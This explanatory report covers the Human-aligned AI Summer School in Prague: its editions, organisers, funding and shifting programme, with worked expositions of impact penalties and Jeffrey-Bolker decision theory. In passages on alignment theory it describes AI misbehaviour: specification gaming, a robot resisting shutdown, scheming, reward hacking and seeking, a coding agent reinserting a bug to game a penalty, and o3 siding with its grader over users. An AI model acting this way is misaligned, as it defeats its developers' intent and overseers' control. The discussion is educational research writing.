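# The Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague: what it teaches and what a four-day school can achieve

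## What is the Human-aligned AI Summer School, and who runs it?

The Human-aligned AI Summer School is a four-day course in Prague on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what the people they serve intend or value. Researchers from universities, AI companies and non-profit institutes lecture to students and early-career researchers, and everyone also takes part in small workshops, panels and informal discussions. The first edition ran in August 2018, and the organisers announced the sixth for July 2026. They are closely connected to the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles University, which was founded four years after the school. Other programmes in the field last weeks or months and provide a research project and a mentor, so the school is interesting largely for how much lectures and conversation can achieve in less than a week.

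### The alignment problem

Developers produce most of a modern AI system's behaviour through training rather than by writing it out. They choose a measure of success and repeatedly adjust the system to raise it, even where the measure differs from what they wanted. Suppose a developer rewards a cleaning robot for every gram of dust it picks up. The robot can get more reward by tipping the dust back on the floor and collecting it again than by leaving the room clean, and nothing in its training discourages this. Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming, which means that a system satisfies its goal as literally specified but defeats the goal's purpose.

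In Privacy Salon's notice for the 2022 school, *Human-aligned AI Summer School*, the organisers recommended that participants arrive with a basic grasp of specification gaming, instrumental goals and interpretability. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal, and some instrumental goals help with almost any other. For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so a capable enough robot has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained system. It matters for alignment because a system that behaves well in a test may have learned the goal its developers intended, or it may have learned to behave well only while somebody is checking.

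The phrase "the people they serve" also raises a difficulty, because a company's managers, its customers and the wider public may want different things from the same system. That system may also deal with other AI systems as often as with people. The organisers made this a main topic of the 2024 school, asking what an AI system should align with when several parties have a stake in it.

### What happens in the four days

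Since 2022 the organisers have described the format in almost the same words: single lectures and series on one topic, workshops and discussions in smaller groups, expert panels, and time for networking, brainstorming about projects and informal conversation. They have also kept the same emphasis on teaching approaches and frameworks more than presenting the latest results. A framework is a way of setting up a problem, such as a mathematical model of an agent. An agent is a system whose behaviour can be explained as pursuing goals based on its beliefs.

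This emphasis separates the school from a scientific conference, where researchers show new work to people who mostly know the field already. The distinction is not always clear in practice. prg.ai, a Prague organisation that promotes the local AI scene, described the 2022 school as an international conference for graduate students and researchers when it passed on a call for volunteers in *prg.ai newsletter #25*. But the organisers assume that people come to learn, and their own description fits the programme better.

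Lectures take up much of the time, but not all of it. *Human-Aligned AI Summer School* (Trazzi, 2018), a summary that a participant posted six days after the first edition ended, puts the talks at about 15 hours, or a little under four hours a day.

One of the organisers replied to Trazzi in a comment. Some readers were apparently confusing the school with the AI Safety Camp, which was to take place in Prague that October, and the organiser wanted people to expect different things from each. The school followed the pattern of an academic summer school, with talks, coffee breaks, social events, a structured programme, and usually no substantial time for participants' own research. The camp complemented it by offering a lot of time for independent research, with little structure, no talks by senior researchers and no university backing. The organiser added that the two events shared many organisers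 and participants, and that they might at some point try a mixture of the two formats.

According to *What is the AI Safety Camp?*, the camp's participants first spent seven weeks in online study groups of three to five people, then came to Prague for ten days, from 4 to 14 October 2018. They worked in teams on tightly defined research projects and aimed to publish a research paper, a long blog post or a repository of code. In the same city that year, an overlapping set of people offered the school as a separate event, a short course of lectures. It would be odd to judge the school by the papers that participants write during it, because its organisers left that work to the camp.

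The later calls for applications list project brainstorming and small-group workshops, which is a small step towards the mixture the organiser had suggested. But none of the calls from 2024 to 2026 sets aside a block of time for research.

The organisers also keep an archive of recordings from earlier years, and they refer applicants to it in the 2026 call. Anyone who wants only the content of those lectures can watch them at home. The reasons to travel to Prague are to ask questions, join the workshops and meet the lecturers and other participants.

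### Who attends and how they get in

The school is for researchers who want to learn more about alignment, PhD students, people who work on machine learning outside academia, and "talented students", a phrase used in every call from 2022 on. Most of the content is technical. In 2022 the organisers assumed that participants understood deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They also assumed some knowledge of the underlying theory. Participants can follow the lectures without having studied alignment, but they probably need to know some machine learning.

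Within those limits, the organisers have looked for different people in different years. In 2022 they encouraged researchers from evolutionary biology, behavioural economics and statistical mechanics to apply their knowledge to alignment, and their notice included a recommended list of alignment concepts. In 2025 they asked for help in reaching technical students and researchers who might be new to alignment but had a strong background in machine learning, mathematics or computer science. They also had some extra money to support participants who needed it. The change suggests that by 2025 the organisers saw the school partly as a way to bring outsiders into the field.

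The organisers admit people on a rolling basis, assessing applications as they arrive. In late June 2025, about a month before the start, they still had room, though they were pleased with the people they had accepted. For 2026 they expected most places to be filled by mid-June. The calls for applications don't give the number of applicants, so it is hard to say how selective the school is. With rolling admission, the organisers also never need to rank all the applicants against one another at once, which would make it harder to later compare people who just got in with people who just missed out.

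Even light selection makes it harder to judge what the school achieves. Its participants could already follow technical lectures on machine learning and cared enough about alignment to give up four days of their summer. Some would have gone into alignment research anyway. If many former participants now work in the field, that may partly reflect a selection effect, a difference in results caused by whom a programme admits rather than what it does for them.

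### The six editions

| Edition | Dates | Planned participants | Long-Term Future Fund grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2–5 August 2018 | — | — |
| Second | Summer 2019 | — | — |
| Third | 4–7 August 2022 | 150 | $110,000 |
| Fourth | 17–20 July 2024 | — | — |
| Fifth | 22–25 July 2025 | — | — |
| Sixth | 13–16 July 2026 (as announced) | — | — |

The first edition seems to have been small. Daniel Filan, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), spoke there to about 30 interested students and sat on a panel (CHAI, 2018). Those students may have been the whole school or only the audience for his sessions. If they were the whole school, the organisers planned for five times as many people four years later. The other lecturers included Abram Demski, Victoria Krakovna and Daniel Braun, and the subjects ranged from decision theory to the unwanted side effects of an AI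 system's actions. Filan had also spent part of that June and July at the AI Summer Fellows Program, which lasted two and a half weeks and, like the school, brought established researchers together with people near the start of their careers.

Less is certain about 2019. The organisers counted the 2022 school as their third, so there was exactly one between it and the first. The evidence that it took place in the summer of 2019 comes from *Epistea Summer Experiment*, a notice for another event. Epistea, a Czech association, ran a week-long workshop on group rationality in the countryside near Prague from 28 July to 4 August that year, and told applicants in the notice that it had scheduled the workshop so that they could also attend the school.

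Three years then passed without a school, probably because of the Covid-19 pandemic. There was no school in 2023 either. Since 2024 the organisers have planned one every July.

By 2025 the speakers came from both universities and industry. The ten confirmed speakers included Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation and the University of Oxford, Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind, Vojta Kovarik of the Czech Technical University and, by video link, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic. When the organisers opened applications for 2026, they had not yet confirmed the speakers but promised a similar calibre and range. Applicants usually decide based on a list of themes, and the organisers release the detailed programme shortly before the event.

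### The people and institutions behind it

The school grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The movement has long counted risks from advanced AI among its main concerns, and in 2018 it was gaining ground in Prague. A visitor to a conference there that summer wrote in *HLAI 2018 Field Report* that the city was rapidly becoming a European hub for effective altruists, and gave the school and the upcoming AI Safety Camp as examples of activity there. The school seems to have had an academic side from the beginning, since the organiser remarked that the camp, by contrast, lacked university backing.

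ACS came later, introducing itself in 2022 in *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, with Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak as its core. Kulveit leads the group, according to the staff page of PAIR, a camp he directed in 2023 and 2024. He was previously a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The group works on agency and on alignment among many interacting people, institutions and AI systems, and these interests have also shaped the school's programme.

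The academic side of ACS belongs to the Center for Theoretical Study, a small interdisciplinary institute at Charles University whose members work in fields such as statistical physics, evolutionary biology, cultural anthropology and phenomenology. A non-profit organisation also supports the group, which gives it more flexibility and lets it pay competitive salaries. The founders wanted the knowledge and better habits of academia without all of its constraints. They also wanted to help people with academic ambitions, and offered to supervise master's and doctoral dissertations. Participants in the school who want to continue in alignment research can therefore find a group in Prague that takes students.

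The link between ACS and the school is clearest in 2022, when Gavenčiak received the grant for that year's edition in his own name. Privacy Salon lists the Center for Theoretical Study as the venue, and the call for biologists and statistical physicists matches the centre's mix of disciplines. In 2025, the speakers included Kulveit and Gavin Leech, one of ACS's initial collaborators. The school is not a product of ACS, however, since its first two editions took place before the group existed. It is more accurate to see both as the work of one circle of people in Prague, who started the school first.

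Epistea's role, where there is evidence of it, is mostly financial and administrative. Longterm Wiki, a site that collects data on grants, records a 2025 award of $706,000 to ACS from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Epistea as the charity that received the money. A report by Linch Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund also lists Epistea as fiscal sponsor, the legal body that takes in and administers a project's money, for a $103,822 grant to PIBBSS, a research initiative on the parallels between natural and artificial intelligence. These records tie Epistea closely to ACS, but its tie to the school itself is looser and consists of the coordinated dates in 2019.

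### Where the money came from

The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund that has focused mostly on risks from AI in recent years, paid for at least part of the 2022 school. *April 2023* (2023), a report on the fund's recommendations, lists a March 2022 grant of $110,000 to Gavenčiak to organise a four-day school for 150 participants.

The number of participants is a plan made before the school began, and attendance can differ from the plan, as the places still free in June 2025 suggest. The grant may not have covered the whole budget, because the organisers may have had other income. The award is evidence that the fund's managers thought the school worth supporting, but their report lists it in a long table with a one-line description and doesn't explain their reasons, which would have been more useful. They explained some other grants in the report at length, including one to a mentored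 research programme.

That source of money has gone, because the fund's managers decided in 2026 to step back and close it. One of them gives the reasons in *Closing the LTFF*: many other funders have entered the field since 2017, the managers have other work they consider more valuable, and some of the grants they liked best carried legal complications. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. It concentrates on early-stage projects, and the school, founded in 2018, hardly counts as one. Most of the old fund's remaining money is going through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several donors choose among the same pool of applications. It accepts organisations outside the United States and plans a round about every three months, so the Prague organisers could apply there for money to run a seventh edition.

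## How has the balance between theory and current AI systems changed?

At the first school, in 2018, the lecturers spent most of their time on agents in general: how an agent should reason, how it could learn what people want, and how it could avoid doing damage while pursuing a goal. The announced 2026 programme was mostly about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, and how companies train them. Every programme whose subjects are known includes some theory, but the share of theory has shrunk, and its focus has moved from ideal reasoners towards trained networks and societies of people and machines.

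### The programmes from 2018 to 2026

A participant's summary of the first edition covers five subjects. Daniel Filan lectured on value learning, or inferring what people want from what they do. Abram Demski gave two talks on agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what agents are and how they should reason and decide. Daniel Braun presented a theory of bounded rationality, which is decision making with limited information, time or computing power. Filan also described how people plan by breaking a large task into smaller ones, and Victoria Krakovna spoke about side effects. The summary leaves out some talks, so the school may have covered other subjects. None of the five was about language models, as OpenAI had released its first GPT model only two months earlier.

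The 2019 programme is hard to reconstruct, and the evidence for 2022 is indirect. The 2022 announcements, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 226* (2022) and in the notice from Privacy Salon, describe the intended participants but not the lectures. The school wanted participants to know about deep learning and interpretability, which would be odd preparation for a course on decision theory alone. But it also hoped to attract biologists and physicists, who work with very general theories. I can only guess, but the 2022 balance between theory and current AI systems was probably somewhere between those of the first and fourth editions.

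Three of the six topics the organisers listed in 2024 concerned existing systems: methods for aligning language models, ways of evaluating how AI systems behave, and interpretability together with the science of deep learning. The other three were an overview of the alignment problem, alignment theory, and alignment in settings with many people and many AI systems. The alignment methods included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely, and direct preference optimisation, which uses the same sort of comparisons without building a separate model of people's preferences.

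*Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* lists three areas for that year's school. Technical alignment research included scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't easily check) and model organisms of misalignment (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them). The strategy area covered governance, economic models of AI development and gradual disempowerment, the risk that people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over more of what society does. The third area, "foundational frameworks", covered theories of agency, bounded rationality, realistic models of goal-directed behaviour and the dynamics of many agents. Two of the subjects from 2018 were now grouped under this heading.

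Agency and bounded rationality no longer appear by name in the 2026 call. The organisers planned five themes. One was what companies do to a language model after its initial training on text, including character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. Another was how to understand AI systems, from the inner workings of a network to the "psychology" of a language model. A third, representational alignment, covered the hypothesis that capable systems come to represent the world in similar ways, even when developers build them differently. The fourth was to re-examine each of the classical arguments for AI risk in light of a decade of evidence. One of these arguments is about scheming, in which a system behaves well in order to hide goals that its developers would reject.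 The fifth was alignment in complex systems of people, AI systems and institutions.

| Edition | Theory of agents or of many agents | AI systems and methods for training them | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Agent foundations; bounded rationality; human planning | Value learning; side effects | — |
| 2024 | Alignment theory; complex systems and multi-agent settings | Aligning language models; evaluation; interpretability | Overview of the problem |
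| 2025 | Foundational frameworks | Technical alignment research | Strategy and systemic alignment |
| 2026 | Complex systems alignment | Post-training; understanding AIs; representational alignment | Arguments for AI risk revisited |

By this count, theory made up three of the five subjects in 2018, two of six in 2024, one of three in 2025 and one of five in 2026. The last figure rises to two of five if representational alignment counts as theory, which is reasonable because it is a general hypothesis about how capable systems represent the world. These shares are rough because the calls for applications list themes, not hours, and a theme could fill a whole day or a single lecture.

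"Theory-heavy" is therefore a fair description of the first edition. Value learning and side effects were mathematical subjects, but researchers were testing both on reinforcement learning, the current AI of 2018. The description is wrong, or at least out of date, for the editions since 2024. Much of the change probably came from developments outside the school. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after the third edition, and by the fourth a lecturer could directly study how a powerful general system behaved.

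### Krakovna's lecture on side effects

Krakovna's subject shows how the early school combined theory with machine learning. Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on the box, the robot has no reason to go around the vase. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would then need one for every other object in the room and would surely forget some. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on an agent's impact, which they subtract from its reward for the task.

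A good penalty should apply only to changes that the agent caused and the task doesn't need, and it should penalize irreversible changes more than reversible ones. Even deciding what a task needs is difficult. If a system cures cancer, for example, people will live longer, and its designers wouldn't want a penalty to discourage that, even though nobody wrote longer lives into the goal.

To measure impact, the designers also need a baseline to compare the world with. The world's starting state is a poor choice, because the agent would be penalized for changes that other people make and would have a reason to prevent them. An alternative is the inaction baseline, the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. This avoids penalizing the agent for other people's actions but creates a new problem, which researchers illustrate with a vase on a conveyor belt.

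A vase is moving towards the end of a conveyor belt, where it will fall and break. The agent gets a reward for taking it off, and does so. But the agent is also penalized while the world differs from the baseline, which is what would have happened if it had done nothing. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the penalty continues while the vase is intact. The agent already has its reward, so its best move is to put the vase back on the belt and let it break, which ends the penalty.

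Relative reachability removes this incentive by changing how the penalty measures a difference. What matters is which states the agent can still reach, and the agent pays only if it has made some states harder to reach than they would have been by default. Write R(s, x) for how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1, and write b for the baseline state. The penalty in state s is then

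average over all states x of max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x)).

Because of the max, the agent is penalized for losing possibilities but is neither penalized nor rewarded for gaining new ones. Suppose the world has two states, vase whole and vase broken, and let R be 1 if the agent can reach a state and 0 otherwise. In the conveyor belt case, the vase is broken in the baseline, so only the broken state is reachable from there. Once the agent has rescued the vase, both states are reachable, since the agent could still smash it. The agent has lost no possibilities, so it gets no penalty and has nothing to gain by breaking the vase. When the robot knocks over a vase that would otherwise have stood, both states were reachable from the baseline but only the broken one is reachable now, so the penalty is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

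Two weaknesses remain. After the rescue, the agent has no reason to break the vase, but it also has no reason to spare it, because the vase is broken in the baseline. And if R gets smaller the longer a state takes to reach, part of the old incentive to break the vase returns. For example, if the broken state has a reachability of 0.9 from the rescued vase, the agent would receive a penalty of 0.05 for keeping it whole. A step-wise baseline fixes both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, instead of doing nothing from the start. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it whole, so the agent is penalized for smashing it but not for leaving it alone.

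According to slides from a January 2019 workshop (Future of Life Institute, 2019), combining relative reachability with a step-wise baseline meets all the requirements but may be intractable to compute. The difficulty is that the formula averages over every possible state of the world, and for each one the agent has to work out how easily it could get there. That is manageable in a gridworld, a small simulated room made of squares, but a real house has far too many states. The agents in the experiments behaved safely in two gridworlds. How to compute the baseline, and whether the method would work for a very capable system, were open questions at the time of the lecture.

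Three years later, in an interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021), Krakovna suggested that an explicit term for low impact could also make a reward function easier to interpret.

### The case for teaching theory

In the 2024 call, the organisers justified including theory by saying that "prosaic" approaches to alignment focus on current systems, while theory aims for deeper understanding and better generalisability. Showing that theory achieves this aim requires cases in which it did generalise.

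The conveyor belt argument transfers fairly well to current systems, because it needs only an agent that is good at lowering its penalty, whether that agent is a robot or a language model. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for fixing a bug, and penalises every difference between the resulting program and the one that would have existed without the agent. The agent scores highest by fixing the bug, collecting the reward and then putting the bug back. Someone who learned about baselines in 2018 could predict this, although today's coding agents didn't exist then. The method for computing the penalty transfers much less well, since nobody can list the states of a large software project and calculate how reachable each one is.

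Theorists have also described problems before anyone could measure them. A reward seeker is a model that comes to care about whatever produces its reward instead of the intended task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post on a recent experiment, traces the idea to work by Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and Joe Carlsmith in 2023. Researchers needed this concept before they could develop a way to detect reward seekers. A detection method was published in 2026 by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour. This example supports careful reasoning about AI systems in general, but it offers little support for the mathematics of idealised agents, which have perfectly consistent preferences and unlimited computing power.

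### Do idealised agents describe trained networks?

The main objection to the older theory is that nobody builds an AI system by writing down its goal and attaching a perfect reasoner. Developers train a network, which makes some behaviours more common and others rarer. The result may be a bundle of habits that no consistent goal describes very well. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) argues that the current vocabulary for language models is probably holding alignment research back, and that a better one would more closely match how training works. He proposes describing models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that particular situations can trigger and that influence its actions. For example, a pattern might make a robot grab any rubbish near the centre of its view. The robot would clean a room without having anything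 like the goal of a clean room.

An experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows how far a trained model can depart from an ideal agent. The researchers trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a hint, such as a remark that someone had suggested answer D. The model was rewarded only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. In different runs the hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time. The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. To check that the hints influenced the answers, they compared how often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested another one.

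Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. An idealised agent with the same goal would do the sum and ignore the hint. The reward never favoured agreeing with people, but agreement often coincided with correct answers, so training made it more common.

Defenders of theory can reply that, with four options, a hint that is right half the time is twice as good as a guess, and that a model this small may be bad at arithmetic. An agent with limited computing power could sensibly learn to trust the hint, and it has no way to detect that every hint in the test is wrong. On that reading, the experiment counts against theories that assume unlimited reasoning and fits rather well with bounded rationality, a subject of the school in 2018 and 2025. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the experiment with a larger model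 that can do the sums easily.

Another difficulty is that what a trained model learns depends on where its training began, whereas an ideal agent finds the best course of action from any starting point. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, uses a simple mathematical model to study how a language model's properties before reinforcement learning affect what it learns. One effect is that behaviour with an early lead tends to extend it. Calculations by Soubki and colleagues include the extreme case where none of a model's possible answers displays a trait. The trait then can't spread, however closely it would correlate with reward.

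Theorists also usually assume that an AI system is a single agent. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, doubts this for the language models of August 2026. In his experience, the part of a model that talks to users and apologises for its mistakes doesn't seem to control the part that writes code or prose. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who seems to have sincerely wanted good relations with the Soviet Union and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. The evidence is weak, since it is mainly his own observation of two models. If he is right, though, a single utility function, which scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it, would describe such a model poorly, and asking the model about its goals would reveal little about what it does when it works.

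### Theories that start from training

None of this means that theory has nothing to offer on deep learning. In the second half of 2026 several researchers began with the training process and asked which traits it favours, without assuming any particular kind of agent at the outset. Soubki and colleagues found that an equation from evolutionary biology, published by George Price in 1970, applies exactly. A trait can be any measurable property of a model's answers, such as agreement with the user. If T is the average level of the trait, s the trait score of a particular answer and w the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability, then

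change in T = Cov(w, s) + E[w × change in s].

The covariance, Cov(w, s), is positive if training tends to raise the probability of answers with high trait scores. If a model agrees with the user in 40% of its answers, and one training step makes each of those answers 1.2 times as likely, the rate of agreement rises to 48%, and the covariance is the difference, 0.08. The other term, an average (E) over the model's answers, covers changes in the score of the same answer during training. It is zero for a trait like agreement, because an answer that agrees with the user does so whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for a trait inside the network, since training may change how the network represents a concept.

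The researchers first checked this on an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers per prompt, which was small enough to calculate everything exactly. They left the trait out of the reward but varied its correlation with answer quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. The equation also closely matched the growing influence of wrong hints in the arithmetic experiment.

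It is a success for general theory, since the mathematics is more than fifty years old and came from a field whose researchers the organisers had invited to Prague in 2022. But to calculate w in the equation, one has to carry out a training step and compare the model before and after it. The equation is therefore better for monitoring a training run than for predicting it.

Predicting a model's traits would require an account of why training favours them. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common in reinforcement learning. They tested it on several training set-ups. They say the existing debate consists mostly of qualitative arguments, and they want measurements that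 people on different sides can use to test those arguments. They hope that developers who know which pressure produces a bad trait can remove the cause.

The new work may also help to settle when the old theory applies. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, which people often confuse. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend, and it seeks reward when it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the answer. In a well-known example, a system that learned to play a boat-racing game hacks its reward by spinning in circles to collect points, but it doesn't seek reward because it has no concept of it. A language model may seek reward without hacking it, as when it decides not to cheat on a programming test only because a grader would probably notice.

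The boat acts on habits it learned in training, so predicting what it will do requires knowing how it was trained. A reward-seeking model is closer to the agents in Demski's lectures because it has a goal and works out how to achieve it. A theory of goal-directed agents could therefore help predict its behaviour even in situations unlike its training. Much of the disagreement over teaching this theory is thus about whether training turns habits into goals.

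*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward seeking more likely, presumably because a habit that works in one environment earns reward only there, while reasoning about the reward can earn it in all of them. In the model, enough diversity makes reward seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the diversity required by about the same factor. If real training works like this, idealised agents will become better descriptions of AI systems as companies train on a wider range of tasks.

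The evidence from real models is mixed. In their experiment, Apollo and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader and some other authority, such as its users, wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, which would fit the toy model, or the o3 result may depend on something peculiar to that model. With one positive and one negative case, it is too early to say. A lecturer can reasonably present idealised agents as a possible result of further training, but this evidence does not support presenting them as a description of today's language models.

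## What did the lectures on agency and decision theory teach?

Abram Demski gave two talks at the first school. One was about his post *Probability is real and value is complex*, in which he argues that an agent's beliefs and desires can't be fully separated. The other was a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. The subjects are connected because an agent inside the world needs beliefs about its own actions, and the decision theory that provides them is also the one in which beliefs and desires can't be fully separated.

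### Expected utility

An agent that maximises expected utility scores each possible outcome, weights the score by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose a walker thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. A dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10 to her, a wet one is worth 0, and a walk with an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is less than 8, so she takes the umbrella.

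Decision theorists usually derive these scores from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to do this using lotteries with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. As with temperature, the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary.

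In most real decisions the probabilities aren't known, so a theory has to infer the agent's beliefs as well. Leonard Savage did this in 1954 by separating acts from states. A state is a feature of the world outside the agent's control, such as the weather, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. Savage inferred beliefs from bets. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely. He proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them.

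This result requires the agent to have preferences among all assignments of outcomes to states, including absurd ones. If "I drink lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, for example, some act must produce it when the weather is cold. Savage's axioms are also reasonable only if the choice of act has no bearing on which state is actual. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't treat her lifespan as a state, because smoking affects it.

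Even the unique probabilities in Savage's model depend on the extra assumption that an outcome has the same value in every state. As *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out, Savage's axioms don't imply this. Suppose a homeowner will pay up to about £2 for insurance that pays £100 after a fire. She may think the chance of a fire is 2%, but her choice would be the same if she thought it was 1% and expected a pound to be worth twice as much to her after a fire.

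### The Jeffrey-Bolker axioms

Richard Jeffrey dropped the separation between acts and states in 1965. In his theory, an agent believes and desires propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take the umbrella". The agent assigns each proposition a probability and a desirability, which is roughly how much it would welcome the news that the proposition was true. Since acts are propositions too, the agent has beliefs about what it will do.

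In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) uses the example of a swim with friends, which might bring on cramp. If a swim without cramp is worth 5, a swim with cramp is worth −5, and one swim in ten brings on cramp, the swim is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4. The swimmer could split "a swim with cramp" further, according to whether she drowns. The theory has no final outcomes at which the splitting must stop.

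The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. Preferences must be complete, consistently ordered and continuous, and they must also satisfy averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when A and B can't both be true. Impartiality relies on a test of whether two equally desirable propositions, A and B, are also equally likely. The test compares "A or C" with "B or C", where C is a better proposition that excludes both A and B. If A is likelier than B, C is less likely to be the true part of "A or C" than of "B or C", so the agent will prefer "B or C". The axiom requires the answer to whether A and B are equally likely to be the same for every choice of C. Impartiality is less obviously a requirement of rationality than averaging, and Jeffrey admitted, "The axiom is there because we need it".

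Bolker proved that an agent with such preferences ranks propositions as if it had a probability function P and a desirability function V. Unlike Savage's theorem, his doesn't give a unique P.

### Why preferences do not fix beliefs

Take any P and V that represent an agent's preferences, and choose four numbers a, b, c and d. Then the functions

P'(X) = P(X)(cV(X) + d) and V'(X) = (aV(X) + b)/(cV(X) + d)

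represent the same preferences, under some conditions. The quantity ad − bc must be positive, or the ranking would reverse or collapse. The factor cV(X) + d must be positive for every proposition the agent considers possible, since probabilities can't be negative. It must also equal 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

To prove this, let Q(X) be P(X) times V(X). If two propositions exclude each other, the Q of "one or the other" is the sum of their Qs, just as its probability is the sum of their probabilities. The new probability is cQ + dP, and the new probability times the new desirability is aQ + bP. Both quantities add in the same way, so the new desirabilities obey Jeffrey's averaging rule. The ranking stays the same because (av + b)/(cv + d) increases with v whenever ad − bc is positive.

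Suppose two outcomes each have probability 0.5, with values 1 and −1, and let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. The probability of the good outcome becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and its value becomes 1/1.5 = 2/3. The probability of the bad outcome becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its value becomes −1/0.5 = −2. The good outcome still ranks above the bad one, but it is now three times as likely instead of equally likely in the agent's view. Two such descriptions of the same agent can even differ on which of two propositions is more probable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes.

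The same numbers work for an example in Demski's post that involves a choice. A traveller can take a left or a right path and doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She hasn't decided yet, so she gives each of the four combinations of world and path a probability of 0.25.

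| Path and world | P | V | P' | V' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Right path, Left World (bandits) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right path, Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Left path, Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |

With the original numbers, going left is worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. With the new ones, they are worth about 0.22 and −0.29, so she goes left either way. Originally, her choice gave her no evidence about which world she was in. Now the probability that she is in Left World is 0.375/0.5625, or two thirds, if she goes left, and only about 29% if she goes right. Her choice has become evidence about a fact it can't influence, which puzzled listeners at the school. Demski's version changes the numbers in the opposite direction, so that going left is evidence for Right World.

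The amount of freedom depends on how good and bad things can get. If V is 0 for the certain proposition and ranges from −1 to 1, then d = 1 and c can be anywhere between −1 and 1. If V ranges from −1,000 to 1,000, c must be between −0.001 and 0.001, and the probability of a proposition worth 1 can change by at most a tenth of one per cent. If V has no upper or lower limit, c must be 0 and the probabilities are unique. Demski's result therefore applies to agents for whom V has an upper or lower limit.

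### What Demski concluded, and what critics replied

Demski credits Scott Garrabrant, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with the idea for the post. Garrabrant built on Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post *Bayesian utility*, which replaces the utility function with a second measure, the Q used above. Demski draws each proposition as an arrow, with P as its horizontal part and Q as its vertical part. The slope of the arrow is the proposition's desirability. Rotating the picture changes every P and Q but keeps the arrows in the same order, as long as they all stay on one side of some line through the origin. The title is a pun on complex numbers, which mathematicians draw in the same way. Bolker's original proof has a similar geometry. Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that impartiality holds exactly when a certain space of measures has two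 dimensions.

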